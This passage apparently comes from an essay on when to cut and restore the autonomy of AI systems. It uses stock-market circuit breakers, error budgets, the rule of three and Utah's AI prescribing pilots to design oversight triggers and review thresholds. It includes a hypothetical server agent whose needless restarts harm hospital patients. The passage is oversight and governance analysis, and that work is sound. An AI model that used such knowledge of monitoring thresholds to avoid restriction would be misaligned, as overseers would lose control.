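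Finally, a trigger can remove a system just when people need it most. This might have happened in 2003 if Iraq had kept firing missiles after the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to respond. Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem for decades, and economists have studied how well their triggers work.

### Evidence from stock markets

On "Black Monday" in October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 20%. The following year, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. According to MIT Sloan, all trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

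China introduced its own circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A move of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The market closed early on the first day. On 7 January it closed half an hour after opening, because prices reached the 7% limit only one minute after the first halt ended, according to the German broadcaster DW. That evening the regulator suspended the mechanism and conceded that it had amplified the swings it was supposed to calm.

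BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes in *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. The regulator could have learned this from old prices before it switched the breaker on. A company can likewise test a proposed trigger for an AI system on last year's logs. BOFIT also notes that a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so Chinese prices might have fallen steeply even without the breaker.

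The Chinese regulator feared what economists call the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it and so bring it on. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which this happens because investors fear being stuck with their shares. Trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model, with prices swinging more as the market approached the limit.

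Other evidence is mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most of the 33 examined limits on individual shares or futures, since market-wide halts are rare.

The American market then halted four times in ten days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges and their advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to trade. The exchanges were judging their own rule and the WFE is an industry body, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise trading, even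 though prices swung more immediately after it resumed. Chen is less convinced and told MIT Sloan that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the shares in the index had begun to trade.

Together, these studies suggest that a trigger does not have to cause a rush. China's trigger was unusually likely to cause one because its thresholds were low for such a volatile market, and the full closure came only two percentage points after the first halt. After the 15-minute halt, traders knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day.

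People who use AI systems could rush in the same way. Officers who expect to lose their targeting software at midnight have a reason to approve the remaining targets before then, and a software team with little error budget left may rush out a release. A trigger that takes effect immediately leaves less time for this. Sifat and Mohamad also describe theoretical work by the economist Subrahmanyam, who suggested that regulators keep some discretion or randomness over halts so that traders cannot plan around an exact threshold. That may work for a market, but a hospital that loses a service would reasonably expect a clearer explanation.

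AI deployers also should not copy the way market halts end automatically after 15 minutes. The time limit makes sense for a panic because traders can use the pause to gather information. It would not make sense for the hosting company, whose client will still be a hospital when the time is up.

### Small automatic steps

As a middle option between automatic suspension and no trigger at all, a deployer can use a trigger that makes a limited cut immediately and leaves the larger decision to a person. Google Cloud describes a series of steps for error budgets that begins with an automatic alert, continues with a call for the developers' help, and ends with blocked releases. The table adapts this approach to the server agent.

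| Event | Automatic step | What a person then decides |
|---|---|---|
| The company signs a client whose systems affect health or safety | The agent must ask before it restarts that client's servers | Whether any of those restarts are safe without approval |
| The agent makes four needless restarts in a month | A cap of two restarts an hour | Whether to suspend the agent while engineers investigate |
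| A needless restart contributes to a patient's injury | The agent stops work on all hospital servers | When the agent may return, and with what safeguards |

The first trigger responds to a change of context, so it can take effect before any harm occurs, and nobody can avoid it by under-reporting accidents. The last is the most drastic and needs the most preparation, because the hospital must have staff or a standby server ready to take over. Someone also has to be able to lift the restriction after a false alarm. If they must give a written reason, managers will be less tempted to lift it just because it is inconvenient.

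### How much evidence a return requires

The database example relied on a rule of thumb: after n actions without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The rule comes from a short calculation. If an agent has a probability p of doing harm on each action, the chance that n independent actions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

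(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an agent does harm less than once in 10,000 actions, a company needs 30,000 actions without harm in the new context. Any accident raises that number.

| Harms during the trial | Actions needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
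| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

An agent that acts 1,000 times a day could complete 30,000 actions in a month, while one that restarts 20 servers a day would need about four years to complete that many restarts.

Evidence of a large increase in danger can accumulate much faster. If the true rate in the new context is one harm in 1,000 actions, the agent will cause about three harms in its first 3,000 actions. An agent with a rate of one in 10,000 would have less than a 0.4% chance of causing that many. The company could therefore have good grounds to cut the agent's autonomy after a tenth as many actions as it would need to justify restoring it. Smaller increases take longer to detect, which is another reason to restrict autonomy first when the stakes have risen.

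Cutting autonomy needlessly is also often less harmful than restoring it too early. The first mistake wastes time until somebody lifts the restriction, while the second may injure a patient. This is why autonomy can be cut quickly and restored slowly. The argument is weaker for a system like Patriot, where a delay can also kill people.

The company can collect the 30,000 actions while the agent still needs approval, and count the bad requests that engineers refuse. But if engineers catch only 39% of the bad requests, as the programmers did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent would need about 77,000 requests without a refusal to support the same claim, unless the missed errors were found in another way. Tests in a simulated hospital could supply many more actions, but they are good evidence only if the simulation includes whatever makes a real hospital difficult.

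If a harm must occur in fewer than one in a million actions, even a busy agent may never build up the three million clean actions required. The company may do better to make mistakes less harmful. If the hospital installs a standby server, a needless restart no longer hides drug allergies, which removes much of the reason for the restriction even without new evidence about the agent. A deployer can also lift restrictions that never addressed the danger, as Petraeus did in 2010 when he forbade subordinates to add restrictions of their own.

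### Separate thresholds for cutting and restoring

Autonomy should be cut when errors reach one threshold and restored only when they fall below a lower one. The number of errors varies by chance, so with a single threshold, autonomy could be repeatedly cut and restored. Designers of thermostats leave a similar gap between the temperatures at which the heating turns on and off, so that it doesn't keep switching.

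Suppose the server agent makes one needless restart a month on average. If the company restricts it after any month with two or more and lifts the restriction after any month with fewer, chance alone will get the agent restricted about one month in four. Engineers would keep having to switch procedures. With a limit of four, chance would restrict the agent only about once every four years. The company could then require three consecutive months with no more than one needless restart, or one needless request, before returning the permission.

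The higher limit makes the company slower to notice a real change. If the rate rose fivefold, the company would detect it in the first month 96% of the time with a limit of two, and 73% of the time with a limit of four. The lower limit is worth the disruption where one more error could be fatal.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is loosening human review in stages for AI systems that prescribe drugs. In October 2026, it let Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes topical acne treatments without an office visit. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

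By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients received a harmful prescription, the true rate would probably be below 3%. After 500 patients with none, the limit would be 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. Neither stage includes enough patients to show that harm is rarer than one in 10,000.

Those numbers would be far too small for a dangerous drug, but they are easier to defend for acne. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral drugs and does not handle severe cases, so most mistakes would probably cause some skin irritation or waste a few weeks. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is weaker evidence if clinicians see the AI's choice before choosing a treatment themselves, since people tend to defer to it. It would be a better measure if physicians chose first, at least for some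 patients.

The stakes are higher in an older pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot was originally due to move to its second phase after 250 refills in total. With 200 drugs on the list, that is little more than one refill per drug on average, and a good record with one drug may not be evidence about another. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now requires 250 refills within each group of medications, which would support a limit of 1.2% for each group after a clean record. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Removing one drug is a much smaller loss to patients than ending the pilot.

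After physicians stop checking every refill, they will review about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If one refill in 1,000 is harmful, they will review a harmful one only about once for every 10,000 refills issued. The pilot will depend heavily on reports from patients and pharmacists to catch rare errors.

Utah sets stricter rules for expanding an AI system's autonomy than for reducing it. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office or the company end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, which leaves termination to their judgement. The state can therefore stop a dangerous pilot, but nothing guarantees that it will.

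Each agreement also expires after at most 12 months, and the state can grant no more than two extensions of a year each. When an agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply again and a human has to prescribe. An expiry date ends a permission even if nobody notices that the context has changed, but with a 12-month term this happens on average six months after the change. Renewal can become a formality, so whoever renews a permission should have to check that the original reasons for it still hold.

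Restrictions also need review dates. The Air Force took over Patriot's engagement authority as a wartime measure and still held it fourteen years later. Someone should have to decide by a fixed date whether to keep a restriction. It should not lapse automatically, because the danger may still be there.

### Who should decide

A company that earns money from autonomy is a poor judge of when to restore it. Doctronic charges patients $4 for each renewal. Suppose, for illustration, that a physician costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes to check a renewal. Each review would then cost $5, more than the fee, while reviewing a 10% sample would cost an average of 50 cents per renewal. Any similar figures would give the company a strong reason to reach the next phase quickly.

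Utah therefore lets companies propose their safety benchmarks, but its AI office and the relevant licensing regulator have to approve the benchmarks, publish them and sign the agreement. The office audits the main figures a company reports, and says the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a human.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every refill before it went to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department also noted that the board's role is advisory. Its answer was reasonable for the first phase, provided that the physicians were catching mistakes, but it would not justify moving to the second phase.

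The department wrote that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. But the AI office has a mandate to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and a successful pilot helps it do the former. Physicians on the board belong to a profession that could lose paid work to AI. Because both sides have some stake in the results, it is more important to set the criteria before the results come in. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office. Federal regulators may also have a say, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether it needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

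Many deployers have no regulator to ask. Under Thurgood's template, disputes about an error budget go to the company's chief technology officer. That is adequate for the online game in the template, because the company loses most if players leave. It is less suitable when people outside the company bear the harm.

The hosting company could let any engineer on duty restrict the agent, but require the hospital's written consent before the agent can restart the hospital's servers on its own again. The hospital suffers from both needless restarts and slow ones, so it has reason to weigh one risk against the other. But because it does not pay the night engineer who reviews the restarts, it may ask for more review than the risk justifies unless the contract makes it share the cost.

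Civilians near a military target cannot negotiate a contract like this. Hudson's independent review would partly make up for that, but only if the reviewers could see secret records and keep a system suspended against a commander's wishes. Commanders would need a quick way to appeal when a suspension was putting people in danger.
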